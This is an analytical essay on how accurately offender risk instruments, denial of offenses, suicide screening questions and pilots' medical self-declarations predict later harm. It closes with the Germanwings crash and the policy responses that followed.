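Adding new information does not always improve predictions much. *The predictive and incremental validity of ADHD beyond the VRAG-R* tested whether ADHD symptoms improved on the predictions of a revised VRAG among 106 young offenders. Each additional point for current symptoms was associated with a rate of general reoffending about 2 percent higher, a result that was barely statistically significant. Current symptoms did not improve the prediction of violent offenses, and childhood symptoms did not improve any of the predictions.

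Men with a sexual interest in children are more likely to commit further sex offenses, but they have strong reasons to deny the interest. Assessors can instead infer it from facts in the file about the men's past victims. *An Efficient Measure of Sexual Interest in Children* tested a short scale based on such facts. Among men with the same Static-99R score, each additional point on the scale went with 43 percent higher odds of a new sex offense. The scale did not significantly improve prediction when added to Static-2002R, a related instrument.

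### What records miss

Static-99R is only moderately accurate, averaging about .70 on the accuracy index. It seems to be more accurate when used carefully. In a Canadian study, the index was .80 for scores from supervision officers who completed all the assessments the researchers requested and .68 for scores from those who sent in incomplete ones.

The score also does not reflect changes after release. The hypothetical man would still have a 3 after completing treatment or spending ten years without another offense. Phenix and colleagues report that risk roughly halves with every five years in the community without a new sex offense, so a risk of 12 percent at release would be about 3 percent after ten years. Evaluators have to allow for this separately, and Helmus, Lee and colleagues (2021) added a section on how to do so to the *Static-99R & Static-2002R Evaluators' Workbook*.

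When uneven policing distorts arrest records, it also distorts the scores based on them. People in a closely watched neighborhood tend to have higher scores and are more likely to be caught if they reoffend, so the scores can appear to predict behavior when they partly predict police attention. Researchers cannot detect this error by comparing scores with later charges and convictions, because the same bias affects both.

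Phenix and colleagues list five studies that compared the accuracy of Static-99 or Static-99R across racial and ethnic groups. Median accuracy was .76 for white offenders and .70 for others. Three studies tested the difference and found it was not statistically significant, but some groups were small. For 128 African and Asian offenders in Sweden, accuracy was .52, hardly better than guessing. In an American study, accuracy was poor for all three groups, at .59 for white offenders, .65 for Black offenders and .57 for Hispanic offenders.

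Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, took Canada's prison service to court for using instruments that it had not shown to be valid for Indigenous people. The Supreme Court of Canada found that the service had breached its legal duty to take reasonable steps to ensure its information was accurate. French later found that instruments predicted general reoffending about as well for Indigenous offenders as for white ones, and less well for Black and Hispanic offenders. That finding does not fully address Ewert's complaint, which was about instruments for predicting violence and sex offenses.

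Researchers also developed most instruments by studying men. *Discriminative and predictive validity of risk assessment measures for women* (Papalia, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these instruments on 79 women imprisoned in Australia for serious violence. A scale based on the women's histories strongly predicted further violence, and one version of the Level of Service Inventory was related to both violent and non-violent reoffending. These results are encouraging, but 79 women are too few for precise estimates.

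An instrument can rank people correctly and still give the wrong probability of reoffending. The rate of reoffending at a given Static-99R score varies between groups, and the scale's developers have repeatedly revised their published rates. Phenix and colleagues call the 2003 figures obsolete and warn that the 2009 figures for the older Static-99 greatly overestimate the risk for men aged 60 or over.

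### Denial of the offense

Many officials still give great weight to whether an offender admits the crime. Public Safety Canada's *Is Denial Always A Problem For Sexual Offenders?* (2008) reports that most treatment programs reject men who deny their offenses and that evaluators often cite denial as a sign of higher risk. Denial can also count against a prisoner who applies for parole. Yet the same summary reports a sexual reoffending rate of about 10 to 15 percent after five years for both deniers and admitters.

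Much of the evidence comes from the 2004 meta-analysis *Predictors of Sexual Recidivism*. *Does Denial Predict Sexual Offender Recidivism?* (Peters and Nunes, 2017) reports the meta-analysis's result for denial as a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, based on nine studies and 1,780 people. If 12 percent of admitters committed another sex offense, an effect of that size would mean 12.4 percent of deniers did.

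An average near zero could hide opposite effects in different groups. *Denial Predicts Recidivism for Some Sexual Offenders* (Nunes, Hanson and colleagues, 2007) found that denial went with more reoffending among low-risk men and less among high-risk men. The increase appeared among men who had abused family members, and some of these men may have insisted on their innocence to regain access to the victim. *Denial and Minimization Among Sexual Offenders* (Langton, Barbaree and colleagues, 2008) found no overall link between denial after treatment and sexual reoffending. In a subgroup of 102 men, however, the effect of playing down the offense depended on their risk level.

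In a Japanese study, men who denied or minimized their sex offenses were less likely to commit another than men who didn't. In *Examination of the Relationship Between Denial/Minimization and Recidivism Among Sexual Offenders*, Takahashi compared 1,484 men's statements at trial with the evidence and checked for new offenses up to five years after conviction. Of the 242 deniers and minimizers, 5.0 percent committed another sex offense, compared with 15.7 percent of the rest.

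This does not show that denial protects people. Takahashi found no significant link within any of seven types of offender. The link was also not significant among men on probation after adjusting for other risk factors, although that test was weak because only about one of the 80 deniers on probation had committed another sex offense. Few of the men denied everything (27 of the 242), so the study is mostly about men who admitted part of what they had done.

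A man may deny a crime because he wants to commit it again, or because he is ashamed or afraid of losing his family. In one set of interviews that Takahashi cites, about 70 percent of men who first denied their offenses and later admitted them said they had feared losing the support of family and friends. Shame could even discourage a new offense. A survey in *Sex offenders in denial* found that forensic psychologists disagree about how much denial should affect release.

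Decisions by boards and treatment programs make the question harder to study. If a board releases deniers only when everything else in their files looks good, the deniers it releases will be unusually low-risk, and researchers could underestimate the danger of denial. If programs refuse to treat deniers, the lack of treatment could make them more likely to reoffend, and researchers could overestimate the danger.

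Some of the men who deny everything may be innocent. A board that requires an admission gives innocent men a reason to confess falsely and guilty men an easy way to appear reformed.

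## Weighing what patients say about suicidal intent

Clinicians have to ask patients whether they are thinking about suicide today, because no file can show it. Researchers have compared millions of these answers with later deaths. People who report suicidal thoughts are more likely than others to die by suicide, but very few of them do. Most people who die by suicide had not reported such thoughts at an earlier assessment.

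### What clinicians ask and record

One common question is the ninth and last item on the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9), a depression form that patients fill in themselves. It asks how often in the last two weeks they have been bothered by thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm. They choose "not at all," "several days," "more than half the days" or "nearly every day," and the answer goes into their medical record. Someone who is weary of life and someone who is planning to end it may give the same answer. Simon, Coleman and colleagues (2016), in *Risk of Suicide Attempt and Suicide Death*, note that the form was meant to measure depression, not suicide risk.

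In the more detailed Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, the interviewer rates the patient's thoughts from 1, a wish to be dead, to 5, an intention to act with a specific plan. The interviewer also asks how often the thoughts come, how long they last, whether the patient can control them and what keeps the patient from acting on them. The interviewer then records past suicidal behavior, including attempts, attempts that the patient or someone else stopped, and preparations. Busy clinics often use a shorter screener that covers only past behavior and the severity of the thoughts.

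### What the answers predict

*Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) combined 70 papers covering about 4.7 million people, 5,811 of whom died by suicide. As a predictor of suicide, suicidal thoughts had a pooled sensitivity of 41 percent and a specificity of 86 percent, so about 60 percent of those who died had not reported suicidal thoughts when assessed. Most of the studies relied on clinicians' own judgment of what counted as suicidal thoughts, so some of these people may never have been asked directly.

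In the studies that followed groups of people forward in time, 1.7 percent of those who reported suicidal thoughts died by suicide over an average of 9.1 years (this share is the positive predictive value).

The results differed between psychiatric patients and people in other settings, such as primary care, the military and prisons:

| | Psychiatric patients | Other settings |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 46% | 22% |
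| Specificity | 81% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 3.9% | 0.3% |

McHugh and colleagues had expected asking about suicidal thoughts to predict suicide better outside psychiatry, where people have fewer other risk factors. But in both settings, the odds of suicide were between three and four times as high for people who reported such thoughts as for those who didn't. Asking missed more deaths outside psychiatry but raised fewer false alarms, probably because psychiatric patients report suicidal thoughts more often.

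These averages conceal large differences. In individual studies, sensitivity ranged from 0 to 97 percent.

### The figures applied to 10,000 patients

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) puts the base rate of suicide within a year at about 0.5 percent for people discharged from a psychiatric hospital and 2 percent for people discharged after treatment for self-harm. The table applies the sensitivity and specificity figures for psychiatric patients to 10,000 people in each group. It is only a rough guide, because many of the studies behind those figures followed people for much longer than a year.

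| | After psychiatric discharge (0.5%) | After self-harm (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Die, had reported suicidal thoughts | 23 | 92 |
| Die, had not | 27 | 108 |
| Survive, had reported suicidal thoughts | 1,890 | 1,862 |
| Survive, had not | 8,060 | 7,938 |
| Chance of suicide after a yes | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| Chance of suicide after a no | 0.3% | 1.3% |

A person who denies suicidal thoughts after treatment for self-harm is at slightly higher risk than one who admits them after an ordinary psychiatric stay. A patient's history therefore matters at least as much as their answer.

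The answer is even less useful for prediction in the general population, where about 1 person in 10,000 dies by suicide in a year. If the figures for non-psychiatric settings applied there, about 400 of 10,000 people would report suicidal thoughts, and roughly 1 in 1,800 of those would die by suicide within the year.

### Large studies of the PHQ-9 item

Simon and colleagues followed 509,945 outpatients in four American health systems who had completed the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire whose ninth item asks how often the patient has had thoughts of death or self-harm. Over two years, about 1 in 2,500 of those who answered "not at all" to that item died by suicide, compared with about 1 in 500 of those who answered "nearly every day." The other eight items explained little of this difference, so the ninth item added information about suicide risk beyond a general measure of depression.

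The item did not show who was in immediate danger. Even among people who reported such thoughts nearly every day, only about 1 in 10,000 died by suicide within a week. Of the 78 people who died within a month of filling in the form, 28 had answered "not at all." The extra risk faded over time but lasted at least 18 months. Simon and colleagues concluded that frequent thoughts of death indicate lasting vulnerability more than a short crisis.

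*Does Suicidal Ideation as Measured by the PHQ-9 Predict Suicide* examined 391,492 patients of the US Veterans Health Administration. Suicide was four times as common among those who answered "nearly every day" as among those who answered "not at all." Of the 310 patients who died by suicide, 222 (72 percent) had answered "not at all" on their most recent form. The veterans had mostly filled in the form at primary care visits, whereas more of the patients in Simon and colleagues' study were already receiving mental health care. The form's lower sensitivity among veterans therefore fits the difference between settings that McHugh and colleagues found.

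In a study of seven health systems, answers to the question from people with schizophrenia or other psychotic disorders were also clinically useful, even though these illnesses can distort their thinking (Psychiatric News, 2019).

### What more detailed questions add

Pooled studies of the Columbia scale support asking patients how serious their suicidal thoughts are, though almost all of the studies were about non-fatal attempts. Each step up the five-point scale was associated with 46 percent higher odds of a later attempt. If that holds along the whole scale, someone with a plan and the intention to act has about 4.5 times the odds of someone who only wishes to be dead (1.46^4 ≈ 4.5). People who reported an earlier attempt had 2.8 times the odds of those who didn't. Some of the researchers who pooled the studies receive royalties from the scale, and there were signs that studies with weaker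 results on past attempts had gone unpublished.

Questions about the past can be more informative than questions about the present. In *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9*, a study of teenagers who answered 13 questions, past suicidal behavior was the strongest predictor of a later attempt. Patients can remember a past attempt, and it may appear in hospital records, while a present intention can change and isn't recorded anywhere else.

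Riblet, Matsunaga and colleagues, in *Tools to Detect Risk of Death by Suicide*, reviewed 31 instruments and found that most were of little use for predicting suicide. A positive result on the Columbia screener was an exception. Among people leaving an emergency department, a positive screen multiplied the odds of suicide within three months by 10.3, and a negative screen by 0.7. If 1 in 1,000 such patients died in that time, a positive result would raise the risk to about 1 in 100, and a negative one would lower it only to about 1 in 1,400.

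### Why people who say no still die

Some patients hide suicidal thoughts. The study of veterans cites earlier research in which veterans said they found the thoughts shameful, thought them too private to share with a stranger, or worried about what would happen if they spoke up. In many countries, the law allows patients to be kept in a hospital against their will if doctors think they are in immediate danger. Other patients fear for their jobs. A pilot, for example, might expect to be grounded. Patients who are determined to die have a further reason to deny suicidal thoughts, because an honest answer could lead people to intervene.

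Other patients tell the truth, and their state of mind changes afterwards. *A Pilot Study Using Frequent Inpatient Assessments of Suicidal Thinking* (Wang, Coppersmith and colleagues, 2021) cites research showing that a person's suicidal thoughts fluctuate widely, with large and rapid changes before some attempts. A patient can honestly deny such thoughts in the morning and have them by the evening. The PHQ-9 item asks only about the last two weeks, yet of the 222 veterans who died after answering "not at all", 203 died more than a month later. Those deaths lower the question's measured sensitivity, but they don't show that the answers were false.

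A later change in suicidal thoughts is a less convincing explanation for the deaths of the 28 outpatients who died within a month of denying such thoughts. Some were probably concealing them, though no one can say how many.

Another reason most of the deaths came from veterans who answered "not at all" is that they made up 88 percent of all the veterans. A group that large can account for most of the deaths even when its risk is low. If the answers had carried no information, about 88 percent of the deaths would have come from this group, but the actual figure was 72 percent.

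Clinicians can partly get around denials of suicidal thoughts by asking about other symptoms. A patient who won't admit to thinking about suicide may still describe being unable to sleep or seeing no way out. *Suicide Crisis Syndrome* reviews research on a proposed diagnosis for an acute state in which people feel trapped and agitated. Adding an assessment of this state to reported suicidal thoughts and past attempts improved the prediction of attempts over the next month or two, although not in one small study of inpatients.

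### How treatment makes the question look worse

A clinician who hears that a patient is thinking about suicide is supposed to act on it. If the treatment works, the patient survives, and a researcher counts the patient's answer as a false alarm. Simon and colleagues point out that clinicians usually saw the PHQ-9 answers and could respond to them. Researchers made the same point in an earlier study, writing that the risks they measured "reflect the consequences of any clinical response" (reported in Psychiatric News, 2013).

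This could make a considerable difference. Of every 100 people who died in McHugh and colleagues' data, about 41 had reported suicidal thoughts and 59 had not. Suppose that treatment had prevented half of the deaths among people who reported such thoughts and none among the others. Without treatment, 82 people in the first group would have died, and the question's sensitivity would have been

82 / (82 + 59) ≈ 58 percent

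instead of 41 percent. The positive predictive value would have doubled, from 1.7 to 3.4 percent. On these assumptions, better treatment makes an honest answer look like a worse predictor.

Researchers can't measure this effect directly, because it would be unethical to leave people untreated after they disclose suicidal thoughts. The assumption that treatment halves deaths may be generous, and some people who deny such thoughts are also treated for depression. Even if treatment does halve deaths, more than 96 of every 100 people who reported suicidal thoughts would not have died by suicide if left untreated, so treatment cannot explain most of the false alarms. The effect of treatment is a better reason to ask about suicidal thoughts than to use the answers to predict suicide.

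### Comparing answers with records and reaction times

Health systems can also estimate suicide risk from medical records alone. *Prediction of Suicide Attempts* (Nock, Millner and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways of estimating that risk among 1,818 people who came to a Boston emergency department with psychiatric problems. Patients answered questions on a tablet for about 25 minutes, clinicians estimated each patient's chance of attempting suicide, and software calculated a score from earlier medical records. The table gives the results on the accuracy index, where guessing scores .50.

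| Source | Attempt within 1 month | Attempt within 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's judgment | .67 | .60 |
| Medical records | .71 | .65 |
| Patient's answers | .76 | .77 |
| Answers and records | .77 | .79 |
| All three | .78 | .78 |

The patients' answers did better than either the records or a clinician's opinion, and adding them to the records raised accuracy at six months from .65 to .79. Adding a clinician's opinion to the answers barely improved accuracy. In parole decisions, by contrast, files usually do somewhat better than questionnaires. One likely reason for the difference is that many of these patients wanted help and had less to gain by looking well.

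The study may overstate how well the questionnaire works, because Nock and colleagues learned of some attempts only when patients reported them in later surveys. As with integrity tests, people who are frank once may be frank again. The questionnaire also had between 67 and 97 questions, so its success is little evidence that a single item on a form would work, although 20 well-chosen questions combined with the records did almost as well.

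The tablet session also included two implicit tests, which measure reaction times and so might detect what a patient conceals. One of them, the Death Implicit Association Test, measures how quickly people pair words about death with words about themselves. Earlier research had found that both tests could predict suicide attempts, but Nock and colleagues grouped them with the patients' answers, so the comparison does not show what the tests add. The most useful predictors were mostly the medical-record score and direct answers about suicidality.

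Other studies also favor combining sources. In *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning* (Wilimitis, Turer and colleagues, 2022), the Columbia scale and a records-based model performed better together than either alone across 120,398 patient encounters. In another comparison, among young patients, an algorithm identified 51 percent of those who later attempted suicide, while in-person screening that flagged the same share of patients identified 37 percent. But the screening also found 55 young people whom the algorithm missed.

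Predicting suicide from patients' records is still unreliable. Spittal and colleagues combined 53 studies of machine-learning models and judged the models no better than older risk scales. Some studies overstate a model's usefulness by testing it on roughly equal numbers of people who did and did not harm themselves, which makes self-harm far more common in the test than in any real clinic. Among patients discharged after self-harm, even if a positive result multiplied the estimated odds of suicide by 10, only 17 percent of those flagged would die by suicide.

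### Asking several times a day

If suicidal thoughts change within hours, asking about them more often should help. Wang and colleagues sent surveys to the phones of 83 psychiatric inpatients four to six times a day, asking how strongly they wanted to die, how strongly they intended to act, and how well they could resist the urge. Nine of the patients attempted suicide in the month after leaving the hospital.

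A single assessment at admission predicted these attempts with an accuracy index of .71. The average of the phone answers raised the index to .81, and measures of how the answers changed raised it to .89. The likelihood of sudden shifts was more informative than the average level. The share of surveys a patient completed was also among the best predictors, and including it raised the index to .93, so missed surveys can be informative too.

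These figures will probably fall in a larger study. The most detailed model chose among 72 measures to explain nine attempts, which makes it easy to find chance patterns, even though the researchers tested the model on patients it had not learned from. Frequent questions are also tiring, and the inpatients answered only about half of them. *Association Between Suicidal Ideation and Negative Affect* tried to reduce the burden by asking outpatients in Madrid two to four questions a day, chosen at random from a pool of 34, over six months.

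### The dispute over screening and risk scores

Many clinical guidelines, including those the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) issues for England, tell clinicians not to use risk scores to decide who gets treatment after self-harm. NICE's main concern is patients with low scores. At the rates in the table above, a hospital that gave follow-up care only to people who reported suicidal thoughts after self-harm would deny it to 108 of the 200 who went on to die.

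Spittal and colleagues reach the same conclusion about machine-learning models. They recommend that every patient treated for self-harm receive a needs assessment, treatment for problems that can be changed, and proven follow-up care.

American institutions disagree about whether to screen people for suicidal thoughts. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, recommends asking all patients over 12 in behavioral health services about them. The US Preventive Services Task Force makes no recommendation to screen patients in primary care, as Spittal and colleagues note.

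Supporters of wider screening argue, with good reason, that clinics have a chance to reach many people at risk. Nock and colleagues cite research showing that about half of adults who die by suicide see a health professional in the four weeks before their death. Most people who die by suicide do so on their first attempt, so a clinic that waits for an attempt to appear in the records will miss them. Research has found no sign that asking about suicide makes people suicidal, and high-risk students who answered such questions were less distressed afterwards than similar students who did not.

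Screening still takes up staff time, and a false alarm can bring stigma or damage a career, especially in the military. Screening can also do little good where a clinic has no help to offer the people who say yes.

Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear how the answer will be used, because the accuracy a hospital needs depends on what it does next. A hospital can ask everyone about suicidal thoughts without giving less care to those who deny them. Simon and colleagues compare the 3 percent chance of a suicide attempt over two years among people with frequent thoughts of death to the risk of stroke in patients with an irregular heartbeat and high blood pressure. Doctors routinely offer those patients preventive treatment, although most would never have a stroke. But if a hospital detained everyone who reported suicidal thoughts after a psychiatric stay, it would detain about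 82 people who would have survived the year for each one who would have died.

The harder question is whether scores should help decide who gets intensive care when a hospital cannot give it to everyone. Nock and colleagues think scores can be used this way. In their study, 31 percent of the quarter or so of patients whom the model rated most at risk attempted suicide within a month, and this group accounted for 65 percent of all attempts in that period. Spittal and colleagues consider such models too inaccurate for setting priorities. A trial comparing patients' outcomes with and without the scores would be better evidence than another measure of accuracy. Both teams would offer some care to everyone in a high-risk setting, and Nock and colleagues calculate that inexpensive help would be worth giving even to their lowest-risk patients.

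### Using the answer to plan care

When a patient says yes to having suicidal thoughts, the clinician learns that the patient is in distress and is willing to talk about it. The clinician can then ask what has happened, what makes the thoughts stronger or weaker, and what help the patient would accept. Together they can write a safety plan, which lists the patient's warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact in a crisis. Since the risk stays higher for at least 18 months, the plan should include regular contact well after the immediate crisis has passed.

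A no should change the plan much less than a yes. If a patient has recently harmed themselves, lost someone close or left a psychiatric hospital, the clinician can offer the same support and ask again at the next visit, when the patient may feel differently or trust the clinician more.

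## Getting pilots to disclose mental illness, and the Germanwings crash

Airline pilots who tell a clinician they are suicidal can be offered care and a safety plan, but the disclosure may also end their careers. The co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 had concealed a serious mental illness from his airline. On 24 March 2015, he waited until he was alone in the cockpit, kept the door locked and flew the Airbus A320 into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

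### Who knew what before the crash

The fullest account is the *Final Report* (2016) by the BEA, the French authority that investigates air accidents. The co-pilot started at Lufthansa's flight school in September 2008 and broke off his training two months later because of severe depression with suicidal thoughts. When he applied to renew his medical certificate in April 2009, he declared that he had been in the hospital. Lufthansa's aeromedical center, which examines pilots and certifies them as fit to fly, refused to renew it. In July his psychiatrist reported that he had recovered, and the center issued a new certificate with a waiver that would become void if the depression returned.

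The waiver did not require psychiatric assessments or more frequent examinations. The center's examiners knew about the earlier depression, but they judged his mental state each year by observing and talking to him, and nothing he said worried them. In 2010, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also gave him a certificate on the condition that he stop flying if he developed new symptoms. The conditions on the waiver and the certificate both relied on him to notice and report a relapse.

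He passed his last examination in July 2014, about five months before he started seeing doctors about his eyesight and sleep.

| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Eye specialists find no physical cause for his vision problems | Several private doctors |
| 17 February 2015 | One doctor signs him off work for 8 days, and another refers him for treatment of anxiety and a psychosomatic disorder | Both doctors, but the airline never receives the sick note |
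| 24 February | A psychiatrist prescribes an antidepressant | The psychiatrist |
| 9 March | A third doctor signs him off work | The doctor, but the airline never receives the note |
| 10 March | The doctor who diagnosed anxiety refers him to a psychiatric hospital for a possible psychosis | The doctor |
| 12 March | The same doctor signs him off for 19 days | The doctor, but the airline never receives the note |
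| 16 March | The psychiatrist prescribes another antidepressant and a sleeping pill | The psychiatrist |
| 18 March | Another doctor signs him off for 5 days | The doctor |

The 19-day note covered the day of the crash. Germanwings knew about some of his absences, since its roster shows him on sick leave for three days in February and for the week before the crash. But he flew on 35 days between December and the crash, and none of the pilots who flew with him reported any concern.

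The German aviation authority could not have found the illness in its own files. Examiners had to send it medical reports that did not identify the pilot, and the department that held these reports could not compare them with the named certificates that another department held.

### Why the doctors and the co-pilot kept quiet

A German doctor who unlawfully reveals a patient's secret can go to prison for up to a year. The criminal code also protects anyone who acts to avert an imminent danger, but it does not specify whether a pilot with a possible psychosis counts as such a danger. The BEA found that doctors in this position tend to stay silent unless the threat is obvious. It thought the co-pilot's doctors probably knew his profession and assumed he would stay at home once they had signed him off work. The doctors and his relatives refused to be interviewed, so the doctors' reasons are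 partly guesswork. The diagnosis is also partly guesswork, although most of the experts the BEA consulted thought the records were consistent with a psychotic depression.

European rules require pilots to stop flying and consult an aeromedical examiner when they know that their fitness has declined, so the co-pilot had a duty to disclose his illness himself. The BEA suggests three reasons why he didn't: the illness had probably impaired his judgment, he stood to lose his income, and flying was his ambition.

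He had borrowed about €41,000 toward his €60,000 share of the training costs. If he became permanently unfit to fly, the airline's insurance would have paid him €58,799, roughly enough to cover that share but not to replace his lost salary. In December 2014 he wrote in an email that the waiver was making it hard to buy more insurance. His honest answer in 2009 had therefore left him with more to lose financially if he disclosed mental illness again.

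### How many pilots conceal treatment

Examiners have good reason to distrust a clean medical form. In 2004 the Aerospace Medical Association cited figures from a company that advises American pilots by telephone. Between 1992 and 1997 the company took calls from 1,200 pilots whose doctors had diagnosed them with depression and recommended medication. About 60 percent said they would refuse the medication and keep flying, and 15 percent said they would take it and fly without telling the FAA. Only 25 percent planned to take sick leave and return when cleared.

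These callers do not represent all depressed pilots, because pilots who had already decided to follow or ignore the rules had less reason to call. The figures also describe what callers said they would do, at a time when the FAA had no program for pilots on antidepressants.

A 2003 study that the BEA cites compared pilots' declarations with physical evidence. It covered 61 pilots who had died in American accidents between 1990 and 2001 and had residues of a common type of antidepressant in their bodies. Seven had at some point reported a disqualifying psychological condition, and three of those had reported taking the drug. At later examinations, six of the seven said they no longer had the condition or took the drug.

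If all 61 pilots should have reported the drug, the question had a sensitivity of about 5 percent, compared with 38 percent for arrestees with cocaine in their urine. Some pilots may have started treatment after their last examination, so the sensitivity could be higher. The study cannot show how many living pilots conceal treatment, or whether depression or the drugs contributed to the accidents.

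### How risky an honest answer is

*FAA Gives AMEs More Authority on Mental Health Medical Renewals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA encourages pilots to disclose health issues by pointing out that it ultimately denies a certificate to only about 0.1 percent of applicants who do. That figure covers every kind of health issue, so a pilot with depression can infer very little from it. The BEA gives more relevant numbers for 2014, when the FAA granted 191 special authorizations for the highest class of certificate, which airline captains need, to applicants with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, obsessive-compulsive disorder or a personality disorder. It denied 160 for the same conditions, or 46 percent of these decisions.

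Those figures are old, and they leave out applicants whose problems were too mild to need a special decision. Some applicants who were denied may have succeeded later. But a pilot in 2014 was not irrational to expect a serious risk of losing the certificate.

Even a pilot who eventually gets a certificate may lose months of work. KSL's *Senate approves mental health legislation for pilots, air traffic controllers* reports that American pilots may have to stop flying for three months if they change their antidepressant or its dose. This gives a pilot who needs a higher dose a reason to stay on the current one.

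### Stricter questions and record checks

The obvious response to the crash is to examine pilots' mental health more thoroughly. Regulators often accept a medical condition if it has less than a 1 percent chance of incapacitating the pilot within a year, because they assume a second pilot will fail to take over at most once in 100 times. A pilot who crashes on purpose can defeat this safeguard, so the BEA argued that the acceptable risk for a mental disorder that could lead to a deliberate crash should be at least 100 times lower, or 0.01 percent or less.

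No psychological test is likely to find such a rare danger. Suppose 1 pilot in 10,000 would crash a plane deliberately and a test had 90 percent sensitivity and specificity. If 10,000 pilots took it, the test would flag about 1,000 harmless ones and still have a 10 percent chance of missing the dangerous one. Most of the specialists the BEA consulted opposed extensive psychiatric testing of all pilots, partly because sudden psychosis is unpredictable and partly because patients can pretend to be well.

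They saw more value in closer follow-up of pilots with a known history of mental illness. In Britain, for example, pilots taking antidepressants initially see the regulator every three months. Checks that frequent might have caught the co-pilot's relapse, which began and worsened between annual examinations. But only pilots whose history the regulator knows about get these checks, so on their own the checks give other pilots another reason to hide theirs.

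Examiners could also check what pilots say against medical records. After two fatal accidents, Israeli investigators recommended that pilots bring a letter from their family doctor listing diagnoses and medication. Such a letter might have revealed little about the Germanwings co-pilot, who saw at least five private doctors, a psychiatrist and several eye specialists. In 2015, a European task force recommended a shared database, which would be harder to evade but would make private treatment feel less confidential.

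### Requiring doctors to report

Canada, Israel and Norway require doctors to report some unfit pilots. A Canadian doctor who believes that a patient is a pilot with a condition likely to endanger aviation must tell the regulator. The law protects doctors from lawsuits over reports made in good faith, and pilots must tell doctors their occupation. Norwegian doctors first encourage the patient to give up the license, and notify the authorities if the condition is likely to last.

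A similar law in Germany could well have stopped the co-pilot, because his doctor suspected psychosis two weeks before the crash. But doctors can report only the pilots who come to see them. AIN's *Germanwings Report Cites Self-Reporting Failure, German Law* (2016) warns that mentally ill pilots might go without treatment to avoid stigma and the financial cost of losing their jobs.

Suppose 80 of every 100 dangerously ill pilots see a doctor in confidence, and the doctors persuade 50 of them to stop flying. A law requiring doctors to report every such patient would ground more of these pilots only if more than 50 still saw a doctor. If only 40 did, more would be flying and more would be untreated. The BEA's report describes the laws in all three countries but gives no figures on how they have affected pilots' visits to doctors or flight safety, so it doesn't show which outcome is more likely.

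### Peer support

Many airlines let pilots talk confidentially to trained colleagues, who can direct them to treatment. Germany's Mayday Foundation has about 300 volunteers and helps 300 to 400 pilots a year. A program at American Airlines receives three to five calls a day. Pilots use these programs, but the BEA could not obtain precise data on whether they work, partly because most programs keep their calls confidential.

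A German task force concluded that peer support programs had "proved their worth in every respect." Its members included airlines and pilots' representatives, who know the programs well but also have an interest in a remedy they control. The Germanwings co-pilot had access to Mayday, but the BEA found no record that he had contacted it. Peer support probably suits a worried, undecided pilot better than one who has lost touch with reality.

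### Insurance and other jobs

An airline can also reduce what pilots lose when they are grounded. The earlier calculation about hiding a fault on a security form shows how this might work. Suppose a pilot who discloses an illness has a 50 percent chance of losing the certificate, and one who hides it has a 10 percent chance of being caught. If getting caught is twice as bad as losing the certificate after disclosing, the average loss is 20 percent of a career for hiding the illness and 50 percent for disclosing it. Insurance that replaced 70 percent of the loss, but only for pilots who disclosed, would reduce their average loss to 15 percent and make disclosure the better choice.

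There is little evidence that pilots or other workers respond this way. The BEA compared two French employers. The electricity company EDF offers nuclear plant operators who become unfit another position on the same salary, and its doctors said that employees felt free to report illness. The railway company SNCF offers unfit drivers other work but may pay them less, and employees there were rather worried about their medical assessments. This difference is what one would expect, but the evidence for it comes from interviews with company staff, and EDF's doctors also gave small teams as a reason for employees' openness.

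Generous insurance could also tempt healthy pilots to invent symptoms if they are tired of flying. Insurers would then need validity tests like those psychologists use with disability claimants.

### A faster return to flying

Some regulators let pilots fly while taking certain antidepressants, which removes much of the reason to refuse or conceal treatment. The best data on any of these options come from Australia, which has allowed this since 1987. Researchers took 481 people with aviation medical certificates who were prescribed antidepressants between 1993 and 2004 and compared them with a matched group. The antidepressant group had 18 accidents and 113 incidents, and the matched group had 15 and 131. The differences were not statistically significant.

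That is reassuring, but the numbers are small. If the two groups were the same size and flew about equally often, the accident figures are compatible with anything from a 40 percent lower rate among pilots taking antidepressants to a rate more than twice as high. The study also doesn't show whether the policy made pilots more willing to disclose depression. The BEA still concluded that supervised programs benefit safety, which is plausible, since many pilots seem likely to fly depressed and unsupervised otherwise.

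### What the investigators recommended

The BEA made eleven recommendations to European, German and international bodies. It wanted regulators to set follow-up conditions for any pilot with a psychiatric history, and to analyze cases in which pilots become incapacitated in flight. It also asked for measures to reduce the financial and social effects of losing a license. Other recommendations dealt with antidepressants and the balance between confidentiality and public safety. According to The Regulatory Review, the BEA proposed rules requiring doctors to disclose possible threats to the public. AVweb's *Germanwings Report* says investigators also wanted airlines to provide confidential peer support to pilots and their families.

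The BEA asked regulators to adopt the recommendations together, warning that adopting only some could be counterproductive. A regulator that added psychiatric checks and reporting by doctors but left out the financial protection would give pilots more to lose by being honest.

The French accident investigators did not recommend changing cockpit doors, because they considered hijackers a greater threat than suicidal pilots. European regulators had already advised airlines to keep two people in the cockpit at all times. That may make a suicide harder, but in 1994 a Royal Air Maroc captain deliberately crashed with the co-pilot beside him.

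### Changes in the law since the crash

In July 2015 the European task force recommended psychological evaluations for airline pilots before they enter service, random drug and alcohol tests, and support programs that pilots can use without being punished. The EU made much of this binding through Commission Regulation 2018/1042, which requires airlines to assess pilots psychologically before they start flying passengers and to give them access to a support program.

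The United States has moved more slowly. In late 2023 an off-duty Alaska Airlines pilot allegedly tried to disable a jet's engines in flight, then told police he was having a nervous breakdown. The FAA convened an expert committee on pilots' mental health that year, and the committee reported in 2024.

On 29 July 2026 the FAA changed how it renews certificates for pilots with anxiety, depression and related conditions, as Ryan reported in August. The FAA still makes the first decision, but a local examiner can then renew the certificate if the pilot provides the required medical documents and has no new psychiatric symptoms, worsening illness or substance-use disorder. The FAA also stopped requiring a report from the chief pilot for most antidepressant applications, so fewer pilots have to involve a manager.

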